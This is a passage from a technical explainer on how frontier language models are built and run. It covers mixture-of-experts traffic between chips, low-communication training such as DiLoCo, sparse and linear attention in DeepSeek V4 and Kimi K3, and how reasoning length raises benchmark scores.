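Suppose 64 chips share K3's 896 experts, so that each chip stores 14 of them. Each chip also has its own portion of the text and computes attention for it. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training library, divides the rest of the layer into four steps:

1. Route. Each chip runs the router on its own tokens and notes which 16 experts each token needs.
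2. Dispatch. The chip sorts copies of the token vectors by destination, so that copies for the same expert lie side by side, and sends them off. All 64 chips do this at once, and any of them may send to any other. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange.
3. Compute. Each chip runs its 14 experts on all the tokens that have arrived.
4. Combine. A second all-to-all exchange returns the results. Each token's home chip adds them up and restores the original order.

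Training doubles the traffic, because the backward pass sends gradients along the same routes in reverse. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from late 2024, has 58 layers with experts, so each training step needs 232 exchanges, four for each of these layers. If a chip sends 200 MB per exchange over a 50 GB/s network link, one exchange takes 4 milliseconds and all 232 take almost a second.

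The amount of data that a chip sends in one exchange is

volume = T × K × h × (P − 1)/P

where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the size of a token's vector in bytes and P the number of chips that share the experts. The last factor leaves out copies that stay on their home chip. The total number of experts does not appear in the formula, and the volume hardly grows once P is large. But a model with more experts needs more chips to store them, and once the experts fill more than one rack, part of the exchange moves onto links that are 18 times slower.

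### One token in Kimi K3

Each token vector in K3 has 7,168 numbers, which take up about 14 KB at two bytes each. Sending a token to sixteen experts can require sixteen copies, or 229 KB, and returning the results can require the same amount. Kimi lists 93 layers for K3, all but one with experts, so a single token could cause 42 MB of traffic in one forward pass.

The arithmetic for that token takes about 208 billion FLOP, which a B200 could finish in 92 microseconds at its peak speed. A B200 can send 900 GB a second within a rack and 50 GB a second to another rack, so moving 42 MB takes 47 microseconds within a rack and about 840 microseconds between racks. If K3 sends its vectors in the compressed form that its experts use, as the design it is based on does, these transfers would take half as long. Traffic between racks would still take more than four times as long as the arithmetic.

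A token needs at most sixteen copies, and usually fewer, because some of its experts share a chip. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that most existing systems send one copy of a token to each chip that holds any of its experts, and the experts there share it. The chip then returns the sum of their outputs as a single vector. Traffic thus depends on how many chips a token visits. If K3's experts sat on eight chips and tokens chose them at random, a token would visit about seven chips, and sending one copy per chip instead of one per expert would cut traffic by more than half. With 64 chips, a token would visit about 14 on average, and the saving would fall to roughly a tenth.

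### What the exchange costs in practice

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that exchanging tokens between chips takes 20–60% of training time before engineers optimise it. For DeepSeek-V3 with its experts spread over 64 chips, the share was about 20% when all the chips were in one rack with fast links. It was 40–60% on H100s, older NVIDIA chips that come in servers of eight, because most tokens had to leave their server.

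The table shows the same report's timings, in microseconds, for a single dispatch with 256 experts and vectors as wide as K3's. HybridEP is NVIDIA's software for the exchange, and "standard" is the ordinary all-to-all routine.

| Chips sharing the experts | One rack, standard | One rack, HybridEP | Servers of eight, standard | Servers of eight, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 735 | 391 | 1,265 | 661 |
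| 16 | 743 | 578 | 5,774 | 1,485 |
| 32 | 769 | 612 | 8,059 | 3,064 |
| 64 | 930 | 675 | 9,164 | 4,626 |

Inside the rack, a standard dispatch takes about a quarter longer across 64 chips than across 8. On the older machines it takes seven times as long, and most of that slowdown comes between 8 chips and 16, when the exchange first has to leave the server.

Besides the exchange between chips, small experts add running time because their small matrices use a chip's arithmetic units poorly. Sorting the tokens also takes time, about 9% of a layer's running time even after optimisation. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time of a large dense Llama model and less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

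Marin, a small team, reached 21.5% utilisation in its 535-billion-parameter run and dropped 3.4% of its token–expert assignments. Wojdyla gives an example in which 64 chips in one rack process 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens at a time. Each chip has about 65,000 tokens, and each token goes to eight experts. At 6 KB per copy, a chip can send up to 3.2 GB per dispatch, which takes about 3.6 milliseconds.

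If the 21.5% refers to the B200's 16-bit peak, Marin's chips averaged roughly 480 trillion FLOP a second. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on similar racks. The models differ, and NVIDIA's library can also train in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that more engineering could have recovered much of the performance Marin lost.

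### Sending smaller vectors

A developer can send less data by using fewer experts per token, which tends to make the model worse, or by shrinking the vector. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) shrink the vector in *LatentMoE*. A learned matrix compresses each token's vector from width d to a smaller width ℓ before dispatch. The experts work at the smaller width, and a second learned matrix expands the sum of their outputs back to d. Traffic falls by a factor of d/ℓ. Each expert also shrinks by that factor, because one side of each of its matrices is shorter.

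In tests on a 16-billion-parameter model, loss stayed the same up to fourfold compression, but only if the number of experts also rose fourfold. Without the extra experts, quality clearly fell.

A developer can then either keep the lower traffic or use more experts per token. Elango and colleagues trained both versions at 95 billion parameters, with fourfold compression. The lower-traffic version used 5.6 billion active parameters, compared with 8.5 billion in the ordinary model. It scored 34.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, while the ordinary model scored 29.3%. It also came within a point of the ordinary model on mathematics and common sense. The other version used four times as many experts per token, which returned traffic to its original level, and it beat the ordinary model on all five groups of tests.

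The evidence on speed is thinner. Elango and colleagues measured the speed of only the version that uses up what the compression saves, in a hybrid model on two H100s. It was up to 6% slower than the ordinary design with many users and 12% slower with one. They also claim that a trillion-parameter model of this kind would run 1.24 to 3.46 times faster than an ordinary one of equal accuracy, but that range comes from a simulator, and they estimated what equal accuracy requires from the test scores of much smaller dense models. Kimi K3 and Marin's model both use the compression, which is better evidence that it is safe, though each compresses only twofold.

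### Shorter routes

Other methods change the route the data takes without changing the model. In a plain all-to-all exchange, a server may send the same token across the slow network once for each remote chip that needs it. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step route used in China Telecom's TeleChat3 models, which have up to 1.1 trillion parameters and run on Huawei chips. Servers first share their tokens over the slow network, each server then discards what its own chips don't need, and the chips inside it redistribute the rest over fast links. With 16 chips sharing the experts, training throughput rose by about 15%. HybridEP also sends less across the slow network by forwarding tokens inside each server, which is probably one reason for its lead in the right-hand half of the table above.

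Memory access times vary even within one fast-linked system. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 chips through two layers of switches, and a memory access takes 218 nanoseconds within a chip, 929 through one switch layer and 2,500 through two. *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange library that gives every sending core a similar mix of near and far destinations and removes most of the points at which all cores wait for one another. The library cut the time of the exchange by up to 52%, but the time to write each token of an answer by at most 11%. Moving data kept the hardware busy for only about a fifth of the time. The exchange appeared to take half of the time per token, but most of that half was software waiting on other software.

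DeepSeek built the constraint into V3 by limiting how many servers a token's experts could be on, so the router sometimes had to pass over a higher-scoring expert. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the newer models no longer have this limit.

An operator can also place experts that tend to process the same tokens on the same chip, so that each token visits fewer chips. Shi and colleagues recorded which experts a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model chose for sample texts, then grouped the ones that often appeared together. In the default arrangement on eight chips, a token visited 5.3 chips on average, the same as if its 8 experts had been chosen at random from the 128. After regrouping, it visited 4.1 to 4.3. The grouping took a few minutes to compute, and one based on chat text also worked fairly well for code and scientific abstracts.

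The drawback is that popular experts also tend to appear together, so grouping them overloads some chips. Whether low traffic or even load matters more depends on the hardware. The arrangement with the least traffic was fastest on a machine whose chips could communicate only through the main processor, while the most evenly loaded arrangement was fastest on H100s with fast links. Shi and colleagues report 1.23 to 1.86 times the throughput overall, but part of that gain comes from skipping chips whose experts had received low scores. At the setting they used for the Qwen model, skipping lowered scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge by about three percentage points. When they compared arrangements with the same amount of skipping on a machine with A100s, the best one was 16% faster than the default.

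### Overlapping communication with arithmetic

An exchange adds no time if the chip has enough other work to do during it. DeepSeek's V4 software splits the experts on each chip into small groups, or waves. The chip starts processing a wave as soon as all its tokens have arrived, while tokens for the next wave are still coming in and results from the previous one are going out. Compared with well-tuned software that runs these stages one after another, this made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times faster in general use and up to 1.96 times faster in work with small batches, such as reinforcement learning.

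DeepSeek also derives how fast the links have to be. For one token and one expert in V4-Pro, the arithmetic takes 6hd FLOP, where h is the width of the token's vector and d is the expert's inner width, 3,072. The traffic is 3h bytes, because the vector goes out at one byte per number and comes back at two. Communication can hide completely behind arithmetic if

chip speed / link speed ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

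A B200 running at its 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP a second would need 366 GB a second of bandwidth. The links inside a rack provide 900 GB a second, but the links between racks provide only 50, about a seventh of what the chip needs. Lower-precision arithmetic makes the problem worse, because the same chip peaks at about 10,000 trillion FLOP a second in 4-bit and would need more than 1,600 GB a second, which is more than even the links inside a rack provide.

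Elango and colleagues made the same comparison for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4-bit arithmetic and found that communication takes nine times as long as computation. That figure is probably too high, because it counts one matrix per expert and the Qwen design has three. Counting all of them lowers the ratio to about three. The remaining difference from DeepSeek's result comes mainly from Qwen's narrower experts, which do less computation per byte received, and from the faster 4-bit arithmetic.

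Training also allows the forward pass of one slice of the batch to overlap with the backward pass of another, so that each can compute while the other communicates. When NVIDIA's library did this for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, the exchange fell from 30–40% of each training step to under 5%. However, the software sets aside some of the chip's cores to manage the traffic, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient in NVIDIA's tests. The coding company Cursor reports a comparable gain from its own software. In its *mixture of kittens*, overlapping raised training speed by a factor of 1.41 across several racks.

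With all these remedies, the exchange no longer dominates training. But they work best where the links are already fast, and a cluster with slow links still has to give up some arithmetic speed or quality.

### Paying twice at inference

During training, each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes thousands of tokens at a time. This is often impossible during inference, and Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), both of the chip maker AMD, argue in *The qs Inequality* that these models then face two penalties that dense models avoid.

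The first penalty concerns how many tokens share each read of the weights. Let s be the share of experts that a token uses, and B the number of tokens in a batch. Each expert then receives about B × s tokens. If W is the size of the weights a token uses, the chips read W/(Bs) bytes per token. A dense model of equal quality would need more active weights, say q times as many, but all B tokens share them, so it reads qW/B. Dividing the first by the second gives

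weights read by the mixture / weights read by the dense model = 1/(qs)

If qs is less than 1, the mixture moves more data per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts, so s is 1/32. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena set q at 5, which makes qs about 0.16, and the mixture reads 6.4 times as many bytes of weights per token.

The second penalty is that idle experts take up memory that could hold KV caches, so fewer users fit on the same chips, batches shrink, and each expert gets even fewer tokens. On 64 chips, with 128,000 tokens per user, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that DeepSeek-V3 has room for 244 users and its dense counterpart for 267. On 32 chips the numbers are 100 and 130.

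Together, these give the dense model 4.5 times the throughput of the mixture-of-experts model at that text length. The ratio is 5.3 at 16,000 tokens and 2.1 at 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the batches are so large that the time spent reading weights hardly matters, and the dense model is faster because the exchange between chips takes 17 times as long as the mixture-of-experts model's arithmetic. The two designs reach equal throughput only at around 16 million tokens, when a single user fills the memory.

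The mechanism is sound, and engineers at a rival chip maker describe it too. Elango and colleagues calculate that a Qwen expert must receive at least 1,418 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, so this takes a batch of about 22,700 tokens. Services that have to answer quickly usually give each expert a few hundred tokens.

The size of the penalty is less certain, because all the throughput figures come from a cost model rather than measurements on running systems. The value of q rests mostly on comparisons from 2022 with no more than 1.3 billion active parameters. The method also turns small differences in loss into large differences in size. For example, a dense loss of 2.34 against 2.12 for the mixture becomes a factor of 3.7. For DeepSeek-V3, the inequality would reverse only if q exceeded 32, so the direction of the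 first penalty would hold even if the estimate of q were far off. The claim that the dense model would be equally good is less secure. By this rule, DeepSeek-V3's dense counterpart has about 107 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a dense model of that size can match it.

The cost model also splits the experts at most eight ways, whereas Huawei's tests of *UBEP* ran a DeepSeek model with two experts on each of 128 processors. Spreading experts that widely lets each one receive tokens from many more users, which recovers much of the lost sharing as long as the links are fast enough.

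Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest using mixture-of-experts models only for training, then training a dense model to imitate the result. Training and serving would both be cheap, but the approach would require another training run and would probably lose some knowledge.

### Averaging rarely: DiLoCo and its successors

Expert parallelism requires chips to exchange data several times per layer in every step. Other research examines how rarely chips can communicate and still train a single model.

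In ordinary data parallelism, the groups of chips that hold copies of the model average their gradients after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at four bytes each, that means exchanging about 40 GB per step. This is routine inside a data centre, but over the internet the exchange would take longer than the step itself.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It builds on federated learning, a method for training on data that stays on people's phones. Each group, or worker, starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser. Worker m ends with weights θₘ. The M workers then average how far each of them has moved:

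Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

A second, outer optimiser treats Δ as a gradient. It combines Δ with the averages from earlier rounds (a technique called momentum) and uses the result to update the shared weights. All workers then start again from those weights. Because the workers communicate once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. With eight workers communicating every 500 steps, Douillard and colleagues matched the loss of ordinary training on models of up to 400 million parameters.

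Workers that train alone drift apart because each trains on different text, and some of their progress cancels out when their results are averaged. More workers or longer gaps between averaging increase the drift, so the developer needs more compute to reach the same loss. Later work at Google found that large models tolerate the method better than small ones. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowered the peak demand on the links by exchanging one part of the model at a time while training continues.

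The start-up Prime Intellect used the method outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers on three continents. The servers averaged their updates every 100 steps and sent one byte per parameter instead of the usual four, which made the traffic 400 times lower. The chips were computing 83% of the time when the servers spanned continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

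Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was then the largest run of its kind. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that volunteers could connect or withdraw at will. Its method, SparseLoCo, further reduces traffic by sending only the largest changes. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published the following month, trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The fastest of those links carried about an eightieth of what a single B200 can send to another rack.

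These runs are still small. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one twentieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute, and INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²². Both models are also dense, so neither run tested whether averaging works when different workers train hundreds of experts on different text.

Low-communication training also can't replace the exchange between experts. Every worker needs a complete copy of the model, which for a model the size of K3 takes at least four racks of B200-class chips per site, before counting activations. Within each site, tokens still have to reach their experts and return at every layer of every step, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce this traffic. The bandwidth needed between sites is modest. Averaging K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would take a little under four minutes over a link of 100 gigabits a second,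 and the sites could do it once an hour or so while training continued.

A developer could therefore combine the two, with fast racks at each site and slow links between sites. Sparse models limit how small each site can be, because the experts have to be close together. Low-communication training lets the sites be far apart, which makes a large run harder to spot from its buildings or power supply. For now, owners of the most densely linked racks still have an advantage with the largest published models, and the dispersed runs are much smaller.

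## Sparse attention and long texts

Mixture-of-experts layers and less frequent averaging between sites leave attention unchanged. Multiplying queries with keys takes so little computation in short texts that the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token omits it. In a text of a million tokens, it would be by far the largest part of an ordinary transformer's computation. DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned attention to avoid this.

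### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons and the millionth about a million, so a text of N tokens needs about N²/2 comparisons in each layer. For a million tokens, that is 5 × 10¹¹, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number.

The KV cache grows only in proportion to the length, but memory can run out first. Each attention layer runs several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel. A common arrangement, used in Llama 3 8B, has eight key–value heads. Each stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, which comes to 4 KB per token per layer. With this arrangement, a model with 61 layers, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, would need 250 KB per token, or 250 GB for a million tokens. One user's cache would exceed a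 B200's entire memory, and the chips would have to read the whole cache for every new token.

### Sliding windows

The simplest remedy is to let each token attend only to the most recent ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) uses some layers with a window of 2,048 tokens in its experiments. With that window, a million tokens make about 2 × 10⁹ pairs, roughly 250 times fewer than with full attention, and the cache stops growing after 2,048 tokens.

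The layer discards everything older than the window. Some of that information can still reach the layer indirectly, because a token inside the window already carries information from the 2,048 tokens before it in the layer below. Over 40 layers, information could in principle travel about 80,000 tokens this way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) cites evidence that the actual reach is much shorter.

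Windows also cause problems when they drop the first tokens of a text. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and most models learn to put it on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts earlier findings that a model's predictions collapse once the window moves past the first tokens, and recover if the cache keeps just four of them. DeepSeek's recent models instead add a learned constant to the denominator of the softmax, which lets a head's weights add up to almost zero.

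To recover distant details, developers usually leave some layers with full attention, and this limits the saving. If one layer in four stays global, the average layer has

¼ × (5 × 10¹¹) + ¾ × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ pairs

This is still about a quarter of the pairs in full attention, although the windowed layers have 250 times fewer. Making the windows smaller would hardly reduce the total, because the global layers account for nearly all the remaining computation.

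### An indexer that picks earlier tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company used in V3.2, keeps distant tokens within reach by choosing which ones to read. Each token gets a short extra key for an indexer, a small scoring mechanism that runs before attention. When the layer processes a new token, it goes through three steps:

1. The indexer gives every earlier token a rough score.
2. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores.
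3. Ordinary attention runs on those k tokens alone.

The score of an earlier token s is

score = Σ wₕ × max(0, qₕ · Kₛ)

where Kₛ is the short key of token s, and the sum runs over several short queries qₕ, each with a weight wₕ, that the layer computes from the new token.

The layer discards every token that the indexer ranks below the top k. Unlike a window, this selection depends on the new token, so it can include a relevant sentence from 900,000 tokens earlier. But if the indexer misses that sentence, the attention step can't recover it. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its total compute grows with the square of the text's length, although each score requires little.

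### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

V4 has two kinds of attention layer, and most of the network alternates between them.

Compressed sparse attention reduces the number of entries before it selects any. It uses learned weights to blend the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. Each entry also includes the four tokens before its own, so neighbouring entries overlap. The indexer then scores the entries, and V4-Pro keeps the 1,024 highest-scoring ones, which cover about 4,000 tokens.

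Heavily compressed attention blends every 128 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The layer attends to all of these entries and therefore covers the whole text, but 512 numbers per entry can't preserve every detail of 128 tokens. The compressed sparse layers keep much more detail but attend to only a small part of the text at once, so the two kinds of layer partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

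Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and because a token can't use the entry for its own block, which would contain later tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2 (49 billion against 37 billion), and V3.2 already had sparse attention, so the saving compared with full attention is much larger. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 7% of its cache. Besides compressing the cache, DeepSeek stores most of it at one byte per number instead of two, which nearly halves its size.

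At this length, the indexer does more than ten times as many multiplications as the attention step that follows, which is why DeepSeek runs the indexer in 4-bit arithmetic. Based on DeepSeek's settings, one indexer score in V4-Pro takes an eighth as many multiplications as one full attention score. But for the last token, the indexer has to score 250,000 entries, while the attention step uses only 1,152.

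### Sharing the cache between layers

DeepSeek's successor model, V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, further reduces both the cache and the indexing work by dropping heavy compression and sharing caches and indexing results between layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 can read the whole text, but only four of these store keys and values for it, and the other 34 use a cache from an earlier layer. Eight of the 38 select which entries to read, and the other 30 reuse the latest selection. Every layer still computes its own queries and has its own window of 128 recent tokens.

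The upper half of the network also has an indexer that needs less computation. The first layer in that half scans the whole text and marks up to 2,048 blocks of eight tokens each. Later layers search only those blocks, at most 16,384 tokens, however long the text is.

Three of the four stored caches hold one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth holds one for every token. Together they hold 2.5 entries per token, which take up 890 bytes in 4-bit format. DeepSeek reports that writing one token takes only a quarter more FLOP when the text is a million tokens long than when it is 4,000.

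The upper layers compute their shared cache directly from the output of the lower half, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. This nearly halves the computation needed for prefill. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

A mistake can now spread across layers. If the indexer misses an important passage, up to five further layers miss it too, and no later layer in the upper half can use any passage outside the marked blocks. DeepSeek saw no systematic decline in its own tests but acknowledges that selection errors could still cause problems in cases it has not tried.

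### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 takes a different approach and stores no separate record of each token in most of its layers. Without the softmax, the output of attention for a query q would be

o = Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

The query is the same in every term, so the sum over earlier tokens can be worked out before the query is known:

o = Sᵀq, with S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ

S is a matrix of fixed size. For each new token, the layer adds one term to S and then reads from it, without going back to the old tokens. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

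The layer doesn't store tokens separately, because all of them share one matrix. In K3, each of a layer's 96 heads has a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, and keys at any other angle interfere. If two keys are 60 degrees apart, reading one returns its own value plus half of the other's. A plain sum also never discards old values, so if a text first puts someone in Beijing and later in Shanghai, the matrix returns a blend of both.

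K3's version, Kimi Delta Attention, corrects the matrix as it goes. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, analyse its update rule, which can be written as

Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

Here α is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, each of which fades one row of the old matrix. The number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the new value replaces the one the matrix holds for the key k. If the matrix holds the value 1 for some key, the new value is 4 and nothing fades, a plain sum would return 5, while this rule returns 4 if β is 1 and 2.5 if β is one half. The model computes α and β for each token, so it can learn when to overwrite and when to forget.

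The correction manages interference but can't remove it, so K3 keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention. According to the Kimi K3 guide for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, the linear layers take a fixed 54 MB per user on each chip when eight chips share the model. If those 69 layers used full attention instead, their cache would exceed 54 MB after about 700 tokens. The 24 full-attention layers still add 27 KB per token on each chip.

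The table compares caches for one text of a million tokens. The DeepSeek figures are calculated from the company's percentages and its figure of 890 bytes per token. The K3 figures are for each of the eight chips.

| Model | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 61 layers | 250 GB |
| Kimi K3, if all 93 layers were global | 105 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 50 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 27 GB |
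| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB |

K3's cache is only about four times smaller than it would be with full attention in every layer, for the same reason that windows shrink the cache only fourfold. DeepSeek saves more memory because it shrinks the cache in every layer.

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Siems and colleagues list recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that use Kimi Delta Attention, and Qwen models that use a related rule with a single fading factor per head.

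### What the tests find

The clearest evidence of loss comes from models with no global layer. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a small model with a state of only 64 numbers to look up exact facts from earlier in a text, and it got 99.4% of the lookups wrong. When they added one global attention layer, the error fell to zero. The comparison is uneven because the extra layer adds a memory that grows with the text.

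Chen and colleagues also prove that any fixed-size state must fail once a text holds enough facts, because storing N independent facts of b bits each takes N × b bits. K3 is far from this limit at a million tokens. Its linear layers hold about 430 MB per user across the eight chips, or some 3.5 billion bits, while a million tokens at 17 bits each come to only 17 million bits. If K3 loses details at this length, interference between keys is a likelier cause than lack of room.

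Larger comparisons show little loss in quality, or even a gain. *Kimi Linear*, the 2025 paper that introduced Kimi Delta Attention, reports training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens in which a model with three linear-attention layers for every global one beat a model with full attention on both short and long texts. Siems and colleagues found that models with this kind of attention also beat ordinary transformers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The quality advantage may therefore not depend on long texts.

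DeepSeek tested V4-Pro at a million tokens on MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation. It scored 83.5%, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9%. Its score stayed stable up to about 128,000 tokens and fell visibly beyond that. Because these results compare whole systems, they don't show how much of the drop is due to sparse attention. Reasoning matters at least as much as sparse attention here, since V4-Pro scored 44.7% on the same test when it answered without writing out intermediate steps.

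The closest comparison for V4.1-Flash is V4-Flash, which has about four times the cache per token. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the base versions of the two models (before reinforcement learning) scored 45.2% and 44.7%. V4-Pro scored 51.5%, although V4.1-Flash roughly matched it on several other tests. V4.1-Flash's smaller cache might explain that gap, but so might its smaller size or the change in its training data.

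Good benchmark scores also don't show whether a model reads its whole text evenly. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot published K3's scores but no measurement of how recall depends on a fact's position. They trained four models with about a million parameters each and found that the tendency to put a lot of attention weight on the first token changed independently of the bias towards certain positions, so a design that fixes one may not fix the other. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how large either problem is in K3.

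### Modest savings in pretraining

Sparse attention saves little compute in pretraining because most of the documents are short. The ratio given earlier, T/(8D), compares the arithmetic for multiplying queries with keys to all the other arithmetic. The table applies it to an ordinary transformer with V4-Pro's vector length of 7,168. The last column assumes that three layers in four use attention that takes almost no compute.

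| Length of text (tokens) | Query–key cost relative to the rest | Cut in total FLOP if it vanished | Cut if one layer in four stays global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 7% | 5% |
| 16,384 | 0.29 | 22% | 17% |
| 65,536 | 1.1 | 53% | 40% |
| 1,048,576 | 18 | 95% | 71% |

DeepSeek began training V4 on texts of 4,096 tokens, a length at which even a perfect design would save only 7%. Linear attention may save no time on texts this short. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* cites earlier work that found it faster only from about 8,000 tokens.

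DeepSeek later lengthened V4's training sequences to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million tokens, and introduced sparse attention at 64,000. Attention takes less computation than these lengths imply, because one sequence usually contains many documents and each token attends only to tokens in its own document. A 64,000-token sequence made up of sixteen equal documents has a sixteenth as many token pairs as a single text of that length.

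The saving matters for the remaining long documents. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start and used million-token sequences for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. With full attention, training on genuinely long texts at that scale would have been far too expensive. Here sparse attention mainly lets a developer train on whole texts that it would otherwise have cut into pieces. It does less to reduce the FLOP count of an existing training recipe.

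### Large savings for reasoning and agents

Reasoning models and agents produce the long texts that ordinary pretraining mostly lacks. For its reasoning tests, DeepSeek gave V4-Pro a limit of 8,000 tokens when it answered immediately and 384,000 in its most thorough mode. A text that fills the larger limit is 48 times as long and needs about 48 times as much computation outside attention, but full attention would have to compare 2,304 times as many pairs of tokens. If the computation per token stays almost flat as the text grows, as it does in V4.1-Flash, writing the longer text takes little more than 48 times as much computation in total.

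Decoding also gets faster, because its speed depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the experimental Kimi Linear model used up to 75% less memory and generated text up to six times faster at a million tokens.

Agents add another cost because they send their whole history back to the model after every action. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens. The finished history is a million tokens long, but the model has received about 100 million tokens of input in total. At Kimi K3's price of $3 per million input tokens, that would cost about $300. If the provider keeps the cache between steps, the repeated part costs $0.30 per million and the total falls to about $33. The provider has to store the cache between requests, so smaller caches make this much easier. DeepSeek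 keeps V4.1-Flash's main cache for at least 72 hours.

Linear attention complicates this kind of reuse. An ordinary cache only grows, so several requests can share the same beginning. K3's matrices change with every token, so a request that continued from a shared copy would overwrite it for the others. SGLang therefore stores read-only snapshots and gives each request its own copy.

Cheaper text generation also lets developers give a model more or longer attempts during reinforcement learning for the same money. DeepSeek found that raising the token limit to a million during this stage kept improving V4.1-Flash on very long tasks. With V3.2, the company deleted the model's earlier reasoning whenever a user sent a new message during work with tools, so the model had to work out the state of the task again. V4 keeps that reasoning when a new message arrives.

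### More ability from the same pretraining

A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token it writes. V4-Pro passes information through 61 layers to choose each token, so it can't solve a problem in one pass if that takes more sequential steps than those layers can carry out. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it, so a longer answer allows more sequential steps. The model can also check a result and try another approach. Chen and colleagues treat this written reasoning as one way around the limits of a network's fixed depth.

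DeepSeek's results for V4-Pro show how much this can add. All three columns give percentage scores for the same final model, with the same pretraining.

| Test | Immediate answer (8,000 tokens) | High effort (128,000) | Maximum effort (384,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| MathArena Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
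| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

The gains are largest on questions that require working out an answer. Factual recall improves much less, which fits the idea that extra reasoning can't supply knowledge the model never learned. Going from high to maximum effort also helps much less than going from an immediate answer to high effort, except on the hardest mathematics and the factual questions.

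Some of the gap comes from post-training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with a different length limit for each mode, so the model learned to use the extra length when it was available and to be brief when it wasn't. The effect of length alone is clearer in V4.1-Flash, because users can set its effort anywhere from 1 to 100. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning and knowledge tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 66.0% to 74.2%. The model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens at 100 as at 25. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens used at 100.

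Agents can do hours of extra work. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of demanding software projects, a single V4.1-Flash agent scored 10.5% with a one-hour limit and 28.2% with twenty hours. The score for several agents working together rose from 13.5% to 32.9%.

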